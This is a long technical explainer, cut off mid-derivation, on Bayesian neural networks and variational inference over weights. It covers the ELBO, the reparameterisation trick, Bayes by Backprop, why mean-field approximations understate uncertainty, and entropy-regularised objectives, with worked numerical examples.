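# Bayesian hypernetworks and variational inference over neural network weights as a source of predictive uncertainty

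## What does it mean for a neural network to be uncertain about its weights?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, called weights, and ordinary training finds a single value for each. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over the weights instead. It makes a prediction by drawing several complete sets of weights from that distribution, running the input through each resulting network and averaging the outputs. The more the outputs differ, the more uncertain the prediction. The exact distribution is too hard to compute for all but the simplest networks, so most research concerns approximations. A common one is variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution to the exact one. A Bayesian hypernetwork is a version of this in which one network turns random noise into the weights of another, the primary network, which makes the predictions.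 The practical motive is safety, since a system that can flag a doubtful prediction in advance can hand the case to a person, fall back on a safe default such as shutting down, or decline to classify (Krueger, Huang et al., 2017, *Bayesian Hypernetworks*).

### High confidence on unfamiliar inputs

An image classifier computes a score for each class. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities: it exponentiates them and divides each result by the sum of the results. The largest probability is the classifier's confidence. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. Its confidence averaged 0.949 on new photographs from the ten classes, 0.80 on photographs of house numbers and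 0.825 on blurred random noise. Neither house numbers nor noise belong to any of the ten classes, so a confidence near 0.1 would have been appropriate for them.

Part of the explanation is geometrical. These networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and inside each region every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If we multiply an input by a growing factor α, the scaled input eventually stays inside one region, where each class score is α times a fixed number, plus a constant. The gap between the top class and the rest therefore grows linearly with α, and softmax turns this gap into a probability that approaches 1. Hein and colleagues proved this for almost every direction, under a very weak condition on the weights. Pixel values have a fixed range,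 so the theorem does not apply directly to images, and the measured averages are better evidence there.

Some methods reduce overconfidence while keeping a single set of weights. Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training set and penalised confidence on them. Confidence fell to 0.10 on noise and 0.33 on house numbers, but only from 0.764 to 0.761 on CIFAR-100, which holds photographs from a hundred other classes. A follow-up, *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023), proves that adding one extra class to the classifier rules out arbitrarily high confidence far from the data. Preventing such confidence therefore does not require a distribution over weights. Unfamiliar inputs that closely resemble the training data are harder to handle.

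### What one set of weights leaves out

Suppose a toy classifier with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, gives class A the probability 1/(1 + exp(−w₁x₁ − w₂x₂)), and x₂ is zero in every training example. Then w₂ has no effect on any training prediction, so its gradient is always zero and training leaves it at its random initial value. For a new input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 4.6, the classifier outputs 0.99 for class A if w₂ is 1 and 0.01 if w₂ is −1. Both versions fit the training data equally well, but someone who has trained only the first cannot tell from the 0.99 that the second would give the opposite answer.

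Krueger and colleagues note that different likely settings of the weights can give "highly confident but contradictory predictions", and that training discards this disagreement when it searches for the single most likely setting. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) likewise attributes part of the overconfidence that ordinary training produces to its reliance on one parameter vector.

Large networks have the same problem in practice. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) examined training pipelines that can return many predictors with equally strong results on held-out data. In computer vision, medical imaging, language processing, clinical risk prediction and genomics, these predictors could behave very differently once deployed.

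### From prior to predictive distribution

The Bayesian remedy is to keep all the weights that fit, each in proportion to its plausibility. It starts from a prior, p(w), a distribution over weights that someone chooses before seeing the data. The likelihood, p(D | w), is the probability that a network with weights w assigns to the training data D. Bayes' rule multiplies the two to give the posterior, the distribution over weights after seeing the data:

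p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) p(w)

The prediction for a new input x is an average over the posterior, called the predictive distribution:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Nobody can evaluate this integral in closed form for a neural network. The usual substitute is a Monte Carlo estimate, which draws S sets of weights w₁, …, w_S and averages the predictions of the S networks:

p(y | x, D) ≈ (1/S) × [p(y | x, w₁) + … + p(y | x, w_S)]

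The samples usually come from an approximate posterior, q, because sampling the exact posterior takes too much computation. The resulting error comes both from using a finite number of samples, S, and from the difference between q and the exact posterior. Drawing more samples reduces only the first source of error. Even the exact posterior covers only the weights of one chosen architecture. Krueger and colleagues note that most of these methods do not capture uncertainty about whether that architecture suits the problem.

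In the toy classifier, the likelihood does not depend on w₂, so if the two weights have independent priors, the posterior for w₂ is the same as its prior. If that prior is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, half the sampled networks favour class A on the strange input and half favour class B, many of them strongly, and their average output is 0.5. With a prior standard deviation of 0.1, the average is still 0.5, but about two thirds of the sampled networks output something between 0.39 and 0.61, so they disagree much less. When the data do not constrain a weight, the choice of prior determines how much disagreement that weight produces. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) also argue in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* that the quality of Bayesian uncertainty depends on the approximation and the prior, and that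 priors chosen for convenience can give unreasonable results.

Spread in the weights also differs from spread in the predictions. Swapping two hidden units of a network, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the function. A layer of ten units allows 3,628,800 such orderings. If the network has more units than the function requires, one unit's contribution can also be split among several in a continuous range of proportions. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) shows that, for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, the variance of the predictions can go to zero as the data grow without limit while the weights stay spread out. The textbook view that the posterior concentrates in this limit, given in the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026), can therefore hold for the function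 but fail for the weights. Since a wide distribution over weights is no evidence of an uncertain prediction, the methods that matter here compare the outputs of the sampled networks.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

An average prediction of 0.5 can reflect two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome, as with a fair coin, and more data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not having identified the right predictor, and more data or a better model could reduce it. According to *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026), a single softmax output captures only aleatoric uncertainty because it treats the mapping from inputs to outputs as known.

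A set of sampled networks allows a separation of the two by means of entropy. The entropy of a prediction is −Σ p log p, summed over the classes. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and for two classes entropy runs from 0, when one class has probability 1, to 0.693, when both have probability 0.5. The standard decomposition is:

entropy of the averaged prediction = average entropy of the individual predictions + mutual information

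The left-hand side is the total uncertainty. The average entropy is the aleatoric part. The mutual information between the prediction and the weights is the epistemic part, and it equals the expected drop in entropy from learning the right weights.

Compare two sampled networks that both give class A a probability of 0.5 with two that give it 0.99 and 0.01:

| Outputs for class A | Average | Total entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
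|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |

Both rows have the same averaged prediction, with the same entropy. In the top row, every network gives even odds, so another label would not help choose between them. In the bottom row, each network is nearly certain but their predictions conflict, so at least one is badly wrong, and one labelled example of this kind would largely determine which to drop. This difference matters when choosing which data to collect or whether to send a case to an expert.

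The case in the bottom row is plausible. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) sampled networks trained on CIFAR-10 and found test images for which some samples gave the correct class a probability near 1 and others near 0. They suggest that nearly every sampled network may be highly overconfident while their average prediction remains well calibrated.

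For numerical predictions, variance replaces entropy. The total variance is the average of the noise variances that the sampled networks predict, plus the variance of their mean predictions. With either measure, the split is what Gillis and Trappenberg call "a modeling convention", because the same variability can count as aleatoric or epistemic depending on the model and the input features. Researchers also disagree about how well mutual information tracks real ignorance.

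### Three ways to obtain several networks

Deep ensembles are one of three standard points of comparison for variational methods. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed them as a non-Bayesian alternative. A deep ensemble consists of several networks (five by default), each trained separately on the full dataset from different random starting weights, and it predicts by averaging their probabilities. In the toy classifier, each network would keep a different starting value of w₂, so the networks would disagree on the strange input without any explicit posterior. With five networks, training and prediction each take five times as much computation as with one.

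MC dropout needs only one trained network. Dropout switches off a random selection of units at each training step. In 2016 Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed keeping dropout on at prediction time, running the same input through the network repeatedly, and treating each pass as a sample from an approximate posterior.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) simulates a particle sliding over the surface defined by the posterior density and records its position at intervals as samples of the weights. If run for long enough, it samples from the exact posterior. Izmailov and colleagues used 512 specialised processors and report that a single sample can take up to tens of thousands of passes through the training data. They present HMC as a tool for research rather than practical use.

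The Bayesian treatment of neural networks goes back to the 1990s. David MacKay published a practical framework for it in 1992, and Radford Neal applied Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) to neural networks in 1995. Gillis and Trappenberg date the practical variational methods to 2011 and 2015.

### Measuring the quality of uncertainty

Researchers can't observe the correct uncertainty of a prediction, so they rely on indirect measures. One such measure is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, averaged over test examples. A probability of 0.99 for the correct class scores −0.01, 0.5 scores −0.69, and 0.01 scores −4.61, so a single confident mistake can lower the average substantially. The log-likelihood is a proper scoring rule, which means that no forecast has a better expected score than the true probabilities.

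Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The expected calibration error (ECE) groups predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the number of predictions in the bin. If a model is right on 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.9, that bin has a gap of 0.1. The result depends on the choice of bins. A low ECE also does not show that a model is useful, since a model that outputs 0.5 for every case in a balanced two-class problem has an ECE of zero.

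The usual measure of how well an uncertainty score separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Each AUROC applies to a particular score and a particular pair of datasets. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026), for instance, trained on pictures of clothing, used handwritten Japanese characters as the unfamiliar inputs, and compared four scores, including the mutual information from 50 sampled networks. A high AUROC can also coexist with poor detection at a particular threshold. The classifier of Hein and colleagues reached 0.85 on house numbers with its confidence as the score, yet a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar images also accepted 78% of the house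 numbers.

### Why calibration does not give detection

ECE on familiar data depends only on the model's outputs for that data, so the two toy classifiers with w₂ = 1 and w₂ = −1 have the same ECE when x₂ is always zero, even though they contradict each other everywhere else. ECE and AUROC also depend on different properties of a score. Replacing every confidence with its square root doesn't change the ranking of the inputs, so AUROC based on confidence stays the same, but ECE can change a lot.

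Experiments show that a better-calibrated method can have a lower AUROC. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, *VOLTA* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.842 for MC dropout and 0.802 for its own method, although MC dropout had considerably worse calibration. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false statements by language models, found that its best-calibrated detector, with an ECE of 0.083 after a correction to its scores, had an AUROC of 0.527, barely above chance. Another detector reached 0.638 with an ECE of 0.372. *HalluScan* tests the detection of errors rather than unfamiliar inputs, but the same difference between calibration and AUROC applies to both tasks.

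Another weakness of confidence as a detection score is that it is also low on difficult familiar inputs. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detection methods on 56 networks that shared one architecture and were trained on the ImageNet photograph collection with different recipes. Confidence had an AUROC of 0.907 when separating unfamiliar images from correctly classified familiar ones, but only 0.677 when separating unfamiliar images from misclassified familiar ones. A method based on statistics of the network's internal activations scored 0.897 in both comparisons, but was no better than chance at telling correct from incorrect classifications. Detection improved with classification accuracy up to about 76%, the accuracy of the standard recipe, then declined slightly at higher accuracies. Krumpl and colleagues conclude that no single measurement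 on familiar data is enough to infer how well detection will work.

Calibration can also fail to carry over to new data. *ODP-Bench* (2025) measured the calibration error of a set of models on ImageNet and two shifted datasets, and the error was much higher on both shifted datasets. Agreement between the models still predicted performance well, with a rank correlation of 0.926 on the first shifted dataset and 0.979 on the second, even though calibration was much worse on the second than on the first.

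## How does variational inference learn a distribution over weights?

Variational inference turns the search for a posterior into an optimisation problem. The researcher chooses a family of simple distributions over the weights, such as Gaussians, and an optimiser searches for the member closest to the posterior. That member is the approximate posterior, q. Unlike HMC, variational inference has no guarantee of approaching the exact posterior, because the family may not contain it. But it tends to be faster and easier to apply to large datasets, as *Variational Inference: A Review for Statisticians* (Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe, 2016) notes.

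### The evidence lower bound

Written in full, Bayes' rule is

p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

The numerator in Bayes' rule is easy to compute for any particular set of weights, since it takes one pass through the training data. The denominator is the evidence, p(D) = ∫ p(D | w) p(w) dw, which averages the likelihood over every setting of the weights that the prior allows. For a network with a million weights, this is an integral over a million dimensions.

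To say how close q is to the posterior, variational inference uses the KL divergence:

KL(q || posterior) = E_q[log q(w) − log p(w | D)]

Here E_q means the average over weights drawn from q. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. It looks impossible to compute, because it contains the posterior, which contains the evidence. But if we substitute Bayes' rule for p(w | D), the evidence comes out as a separate term:

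KL(q || posterior) = E_q[log q(w) − log p(D | w) − log p(w)] + log p(D)

The evidence lower bound (ELBO) is the bracketed average with its sign reversed. Moving it to the other side gives

log p(D) = ELBO + KL(q || posterior)

The left-hand side, log p(D), does not depend on q, so any change to q that raises the ELBO lowers the KL divergence by the same amount. Maximising the ELBO therefore fits q to the posterior, even though p(D) is unknown. Estimating the ELBO requires only the likelihood, the prior density and the density of q, averaged over samples from q. Because the KL divergence is never negative, the ELBO cannot exceed log p(D), which is why it is called the evidence lower bound.

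Grouping the prior with q gives the more familiar form:

ELBO = E_q[log p(D | w)] − KL(q || prior)

The expected log-likelihood is high when q puts probability on weights that fit the data, and the KL term penalizes q for moving away from the prior. Grouping the prior with the likelihood instead leaves the entropy of q as a separate term. Changing the coefficient on that entropy changes how wide the best q is.

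Because log p(D) is unknown for a real network, the ELBO alone doesn't show how close q is to the posterior. An ELBO of −5,000 could come from a good q for a model that fits badly or a bad q for a model that fits well. Blei and colleagues note that people still use the ELBO to choose between models, which sometimes works but has no theoretical justification.

### A model with one weight

All of this can be checked by hand in a model with a single weight. Suppose y = wx plus normal noise with variance 1, the prior on w is N(0, 1), a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the data are one observation, x = 1 and y = 2. The prior is centred on w = 0 and the likelihood on w = 2, both with variance 1, so the posterior is N(1, 0.5). Before the observation, y has mean 0 and variance 2, so the log evidence is −½ log(4π) − 1, or about −2.27.

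For a Gaussian q with mean m and variance s², both parts of the ELBO have exact formulas. The expected log-likelihood is −½ log(2π) − ½[(2 − m)² + s²], and the KL divergence to the prior is ½(s² + m² − 1 − log s²). Four choices of q give these values:

| q | Expected log-likelihood | KL to prior | ELBO | KL to posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(0, 1), the prior | −3.42 | 0 | −3.42 | 1.15 |
| N(1, 0.1) | −1.47 | 1.20 | −2.67 | 0.40 |
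| N(1, 0.5), the posterior | −1.67 | 0.60 | −2.27 | 0 |
| N(1, 1) | −1.92 | 0.50 | −2.42 | 0.15 |

The last two columns add up to −2.27 in every row. Reducing q's variance from the exact value of 0.5 to 0.1 lowers the ELBO by 0.40, which equals the KL divergence from N(1, 0.1) to the posterior.

The narrow q fits the observation better than the posterior does, with an expected log-likelihood of −1.47 against −1.67. If the objective included only the expected log-likelihood, the best q would have zero variance. The −½ log s² in the KL term prevents this because it grows without limit as the variance approaches zero.

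### From message length to sampled weights

According to Blei and colleagues, Peterson and Anderson (1987) developed what was arguably the first variational procedure for a particular model, a neural network. Work on distributions over weights started with Hinton and van Camp (1993). *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* derives its objective from data compression. It imagines a sender who knows the inputs and the correct outputs, and a receiver who knows only the inputs. The sender trains a network, transmits its weights, and then transmits the corrections that turn the network's outputs into the right ones. The best network is the one with the shortest total message. Precise weights take many bits to send, and many weights don't need to be precise, so Hinton and van Camp gave each weight a Gaussian distribution with its own mean and variance.

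Their "bits back" argument gives the message length needed to send such a noisy weight. The sender uses a string of random bits to draw a precise value w from q, then encodes w with a code suited to the prior. The encoded value has length −log p(w), plus a constant that depends on the number of decimal places. The receiver, who now has the weights and the corrections, can rerun the sender's learning algorithm to recover q, then use q and w to recover the random bits. Because those bits can carry an extra message, the sender subtracts their length, which is −log q(w) plus the same constant. The average net length is E_q[log q(w) − log p(w)], the KL divergence from q to the prior. The corrections add the expected negative log-likelihood, so the total expected length is the negative ELBO. In the one-weight model, sending N(1, 0.1) takes 1.20 nats and sending N(1, 0.5) takes 0.60. *Variational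 Learning and Bits-Back Coding* (Honkela and Valpola, 2004) credits the coding scheme to Wallace in 1990.

Hinton and van Camp could compute the expected error exactly, but only for networks with one hidden layer and linear outputs, and they needed precomputed tables to do so. They tested the method on predicting the effectiveness of peptide molecules, using 105 training cases and a network with 521 weights. The squared error on the test cases, as a fraction of the error from always guessing their mean, was 0.286. It was 0.967 for the same network trained without noise or a penalty on its weights, and 0.317 for the best network trained with ordinary weight decay, which penalizes squared weights.

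Hinton and van Camp reached this result only by multiplying the penalty on the weights by 0.05 at first and raising the multiplier to 1 in stages. With the full penalty from the start, the optimiser soon made all the weights equal and predicted the training mean for every molecule. They called it "a serious embarrassment" that this solution had the shortest message, and so the best value of the objective, even though another q made better predictions.

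The method then went largely unused for eighteen years. Graves (2011), in *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks*, attributed this to integrals that have no exact solution for most architectures. Graves replaced them with averages over weights sampled from q, which made the method applicable to almost any network that gradient descent can train. The gradient for each mean was simple to estimate from samples, but the gradient for each variance required second derivatives, which Graves approximated with squared first derivatives. This approximation is exact only if the network models the data perfectly.

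On TIMIT, a collection of recorded sentences for testing speech recognition, a recurrent network with 139,536 weights misrecognised 27.1% of speech sounds after ordinary training. Adding random noise of a fixed size to every weight reduced the error to 25.4%. Learning a mean and variance for every weight reduced it to 23.8%, but took 384 passes through the data, compared with 44 for ordinary training. These error rates measure only accuracy. Graves wrote that a trained network should ideally average its predictions over q, but found that the single most probable set of weights seemed to work well in practice. Predicting with that single set discards the disagreement between networks sampled from q.

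### Gradients through random weights

The ELBO is easy to estimate by sampling weights from q, but training also requires its gradient with respect to the parameters of q. This gradient is harder to compute because those parameters determine which weights are sampled, and ordinary differentiation does not work through a random draw.

One general solution is the score-function estimator, which multiplies the loss at each sampled w by the gradient of log q(w). It works for both discrete and continuous variables and does not need the derivative of the loss. *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* (2026) notes that the estimator is unbiased under suitable conditions but can have high variance. In *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, Kingma and Welling (2013) judged the variance too high for their purposes and used the reparameterisation trick instead.

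The trick is to draw the randomness from a fixed distribution and then transform it. Instead of drawing w from N(μ, σ²), we draw ε from N(0, 1) and set

w = μ + σε

The weight has the same distribution as before, but it is now an ordinary differentiable function of μ and σ. Its derivative is 1 with respect to μ and ε with respect to σ, and the chain rule does the rest. For a cost f that depends on the weights and on the parameters θ of q,

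∂/∂θ E_q[f(w, θ)] = E_ε[(∂f/∂w)(∂w/∂θ) + ∂f/∂θ]

and a single draw of ε gives an unbiased estimate of the right-hand side.

The reparameterised estimate can have much lower variance than the score-function estimate. For example, suppose the cost is w² and q is N(μ, 1). The expected cost is μ² + 1, so the true gradient with respect to μ is 2μ. The reparameterised estimate from one draw is 2(μ + ε), which has variance 4 for every μ. The score-function estimate, (μ + ε)²ε, has the same mean, but its variance is 30 at μ = 1 and 222 at μ = 3. The reparameterised estimate varies less because it uses the slope of the cost at the sampled point, whereas the score-function estimate relies on how the cost varies between samples.

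This estimator is less general because the transformation must be differentiable, which rules out discrete weights unless a continuous approximation replaces them. Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues (2019) survey both estimators and a third family, measure-valued gradients, in *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning*.

### Bayes by Backprop

Kingma and Welling mainly used the trick for hidden variables attached to individual data points. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, applied it to the weights themselves and named the result Bayes by Backprop. It removed the approximation in Graves's variance gradient and allowed priors other than Gaussians. Their q is a mean-field approximation, with an independent Gaussian for each weight. Each weight has a mean μ and a second parameter ρ, which sets the standard deviation through σ = log(1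 + exp(ρ)) so that σ stays positive. One training step goes as follows:

1. Draw ε from a standard normal distribution, with one number for each weight.
2. Form the weights, w = μ + σε.
3. Run the training data through the network with these weights and compute the cost f = log q(w) − log p(w) − log p(D | w), a one-sample estimate of the negative ELBO.
4. Backpropagate to obtain ∂f/∂w, as in ordinary training.
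5. Compute the gradient for each mean, ∂f/∂w + ∂f/∂μ, and for each ρ, (∂f/∂w) × ε/(1 + exp(−ρ)) + ∂f/∂ρ.
6. Subtract a small multiple of these gradients from μ and ρ, then start again with new noise.

In the one-weight model, the gradient for μ is 2w − 2, and the gradient for σ is (2w − 2)ε − 1/σ. Suppose q starts at the prior, with μ = 0 and σ = 1. A draw of ε = 0.5 gives w = 0.5 and a gradient of −1 for the mean, while ε = −1 gives w = −1 and a gradient of −4. The gradients vary from draw to draw, but their averages over ε are 2μ − 2 for the mean and 2σ − 1/σ for the standard deviation. These averages start at −2 and 1, so gradient descent on average raises the mean and lowers the standard deviation. Both averages reach zero at μ = 1 and σ² = 0.5, which match the exact posterior.

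In practice, training uses minibatches, which are small random portions of the data. The KL term applies to the whole dataset, so each of M minibatches should include only a fraction of it, normally 1/M. Otherwise a single pass through the data would count the KL term M times. Blundell and colleagues found it useful to split the term unevenly, with about half going to the first minibatch, a quarter to the next, and so on, so that the prior dominates early in each pass and the data later. They also estimated the KL term by sampling, which let them choose priors for which no exact formula exists. Kingma and Welling say the exact formula for Gaussians typically gives less noisy estimates, but Blundell and colleagues found that sampling performed no worse.

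This choice of prior strongly affected accuracy. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a network with two layers of 1,200 units had an error rate of 1.88% after ordinary training and 1.36% with dropout. Bayes by Backprop had an error rate of 2.04% with a Gaussian prior and 1.32% with a prior that mixes a wide Gaussian and a very narrow one. Each of its training steps took about twice as long as with dropout, and q has two parameters for every weight of the network.

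Error rates on familiar digits don't measure the quality of the uncertainty estimates, but two other experiments in the paper give some evidence about it. In one, the network fitted a noisy curve. Its prediction intervals widened where there were no training points, while an ordinary network's stayed narrow. The evidence is a plot of a single curve, without a comparison to the exact posterior.

In the other experiment, an agent used sampled weights to decide whether to eat mushrooms, given their features. Eating an edible mushroom gave a reward of 5, eating a poisonous one gave −35 or 5 with equal probability, and declining gave 0. At each step the agent drew two sets of weights from q, averaged the rewards they predicted for each action, and took the action with the higher average. Its choices varied because the weights were uncertain, and varied less as evidence accumulated. It tried both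 actions from the start and soon chose almost perfectly, whereas an agent that always followed a single ordinary network ate nothing for about the first 1,000 steps. Blundell and colleagues had expected that an overly narrow q might make their agent stop exploring too soon, since researchers already knew that variational methods understate uncertainty, but they did not see this happen.

### Why q tends to be too narrow

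The understatement comes from the direction of the KL divergence. KL(q || posterior) averages log q(w) − log p(w | D) over weights drawn from q. If q puts probability where the posterior is close to zero, this difference is very large there and the divergence rises steeply. If q has almost no probability in a region where the posterior has some, samples from q rarely land there, so the omission adds little to the divergence. In the one-weight model, a q with the right mean and a variance five times too small has a divergence of 0.40, while a variance five times too large gives 1.20.

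The effect is stronger when the posterior has several separate peaks, or modes. Suppose the posterior is an equal mixture of N(−5, 1) and N(5, 1), and q must be a single Gaussian. If q matches one of the peaks, KL(q || posterior) is log 2, or 0.69, because the posterior density there is half that of q. If q instead has the mean and variance of the whole mixture, N(0, 26), the divergence is about 3.7, because much of q lies in the empty region between the peaks or far outside them. The optimiser therefore settles on one peak. The opposite divergence, KL(posterior || q), is lower for the wide Gaussian (about 0.9) than for the narrow one (24). Variational inference can't simply switch to it, because it requires averages over the posterior, which the method is meant to avoid computing.

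Minka (2005), in *Divergence measures and message passing*, describes KL(q || posterior) as "zero-forcing", since q must be zero wherever the target is zero, and illustrates the consequence with two binary variables. x equals 1 with probability 3/4, and y is an exact copy of x. A mean-field q treats them as independent, so unless it is certain about both, it gives some probability to x and y being different, which is impossible under the target. The best q therefore assigns probability 1 to x = 1 instead of 3/4, even though the copy adds no information about x.

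The effect of missing a mode depends on whether its predictions differ from those of the modes q covers. Modes that differ only in the order of the hidden units give the same predictions, so covering one of them is enough. Blei and colleagues make the corresponding point about clustering models. But if two modes fit the training data and give different predictions on new inputs, a q that covers only one of them leaves out that difference. Which mode q covers can depend on its starting point, since the ELBO generally has many local maxima.

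### Two correlated weights

A mean-field q can be badly wrong even when the posterior is a single Gaussian. Suppose two weights, w₁ and w₂, have posterior variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Margossian and Saul (2023) prove in *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off* that the best mean-field Gaussian has the right means, and that each of its variances is 1 divided by the corresponding diagonal entry of the inverse covariance matrix. Here both entries are 1/0.19, so both variances are 0.19 instead of 1. This is the variance w₁ would have if we knew w₂ exactly, since 1 − 0.9² = 0.19.

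Predictions depend on combinations of weights, and the mean-field q can understate or overstate the variance of a combination. The true variance of w₁ + w₂ is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 3.8, and that of w₁ − w₂ is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.2. The mean-field q has no correlation between the weights, so both variances become 0.19 + 0.19 = 0.38, which is a tenth of the true value for the sum and almost twice the true value for the difference.

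This posterior can arise from a linear model with two weights. Suppose y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ plus noise with variance 1, each weight has an independent prior N(0, 1.9), and every training input has x₂ = −x₁. The training data then depend on the weights only through w₁ − w₂. If the squares of the x₁ values add up to about 4.74, the posterior has the variances and correlation above. For a new input with x₁ = x₂ = 1, a kind the training set doesn't cover, the prediction is w₁ + w₂. The data don't constrain this sum, so its posterior variance is 3.8, the same as its prior variance. Under the mean-field q, the variance is only 0.38, a tenth of the correct value.

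This would not happen in the toy classifier from the previous section, because its two weights are independent in the posterior, so a mean-field q can keep the full prior spread of w₂. The approximation fails when the direction in weight space that the data do not constrain involves several weights.

Choosing a different measure of closeness does not solve the problem. Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul (2024), in *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification*, prove that if the target has correlations, a mean-field q can match at most one of three things: the variance of each variable, the diagonal of the inverse covariance matrix, or the generalised variance, which is the determinant of the covariance matrix and for Gaussians fixes the entropy. Minimising KL(q || posterior) matches the inverse covariance entries, and minimising KL(posterior || q) matches the variances. In the two-weight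 case the options are:

| Distribution | Variance of each weight | Variance of w₁ + w₂ | Variance of w₁ − w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 1 | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| q that minimises KL(q \|\| posterior) | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| q that matches the entropy | 0.44 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| q that minimises KL(posterior \|\| q) | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Even when q has the correct variance for every weight, it gives the wrong variance for both combinations, and its variance for w₁ − w₂ is now ten times too large.

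A small KL divergence per weight does not mean that the variances are accurate either. Margossian and Saul study the case in which every pair of variables has the same correlation. With a correlation of 0.9 and two weights, their formulas give a divergence of 0.42 per weight, and each mean-field variance is 0.19 of its true value. With 64 weights, the divergence is only 0.04 per weight, but each variance is 0.10 of its true value. As the number of weights grows, the divergence per weight goes to zero while the variances approach a tenth of their true values. These results are exact for Gaussian targets. On the other posteriors they tested, mean-field variances were too small on average, but not for every variable.

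Hinton and van Camp were already unsure how much they lost by ignoring correlations. David MacKay had told them that correlations are significant around the solutions found by ordinary training. They replied that variational training might lead to different solutions, because an independent q incurs an extra penalty where the posterior has strong correlations, which pushes the optimiser towards regions where the weights are closer to independent. The two-weight model has no such region, since a Gaussian posterior has the same correlations everywhere. In a network's posterior, correlations can differ between regions, so experiments on real networks are needed to tell whether the mean-field approximation does as much damage there.

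## How do entropy-regularised objectives relate to the evidence lower bound?

Splitting the KL divergence from q to the prior into its two parts gives another form of the ELBO:

ELBO = E_q[log p(D | w)] + E_q[log p(w)] + H(q)

Here H(q) = −E_q[log q(w)] is the entropy of q. If L(w) stands for the loss −log p(D | w) − log p(w), maximising the ELBO is the same as minimising

E_q[L(w)] − H(q)

Many methods for generating weights minimise an average loss minus a multiple of an entropy. Only a few of these objectives are ELBOs. The others can make the weight distribution q far too wide or too narrow, or give it a spread that reflects something other than uncertainty about the weights.

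### Training without the entropy term

The loss term is an average over q, so it can never be lower than the loss at the single best setting of the weights. On its own, it is therefore lowest when q puts all its probability on that setting. Krueger and colleagues note that the entropy is the only part of the ELBO that encourages q to spread out. The other two terms push a hypernetwork to ignore its noise input and always output the most probable weights.

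In the one-weight model from the previous section, the average gradient for the standard deviation σ was 2σ − 1/σ. The 2σ comes from the loss and the −1/σ from the entropy. Without the entropy term, gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 multiplies σ by 0.8 each step, so σ falls from 1 to about 0.01 in 20 steps.

Such a collapse does not always show in the averaged prediction. In the toy classifier, the data do not constrain w₂, and a N(0, 1) prior is highest at w₂ = 0. Without the entropy term, every sampled network would have w₂ = 0 and output 0.5 on the strange input. The average is 0.5 under the exact posterior too, but the collapsed networks all agree, so the mutual information is zero and all the uncertainty looks aleatoric.

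Sheikh, Rasul and colleagues (2017), in *Stochastic Maximum Likelihood Optimization via Hypernetworks*, trained a hypernetwork on the likelihood alone. Their derivation starts from the marginal likelihood, which averages the likelihood over sampled weights before taking the logarithm. But the loss they minimise draws one set of weights per data point and sums the individual losses, without an entropy or prior term. They acknowledge that the weight distribution q may shrink to a single point or settle on several equally good regions. On three regression datasets, they tracked the standard deviation of the generated weights during training and describe q as converging to a point, along paths that differed notably between datasets.

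The method still predicted more accurately than ordinary training in most of Sheikh and colleagues' tests. On MNIST, with two hidden layers of 400 units, its error rate was 1.26%, compared with 1.43% for ordinary training. They suggest this may be because training starts with a large population of candidate solutions that gradually shrinks. If so, the noise helped the search for good weights, but any spread left at the end depends on when training stopped and does not measure uncertainty.

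### The distribution that minimises loss minus entropy

With a weight T on the entropy and any loss L, the objective is

J(q) = E_q[L(w)] − T H(q)

To find the best q, define a distribution g that gives more probability to weights with a lower loss:

g(w) = exp(−L(w)/T) / Z, where Z = ∫ exp(−L(w)/T) dw

Taking logarithms gives L(w) = −T log g(w) − T log Z. If we substitute this into the objective, it becomes

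J(q) = T E_q[log q(w) − log g(w)] − T log Z = T KL(q || g) − T log Z

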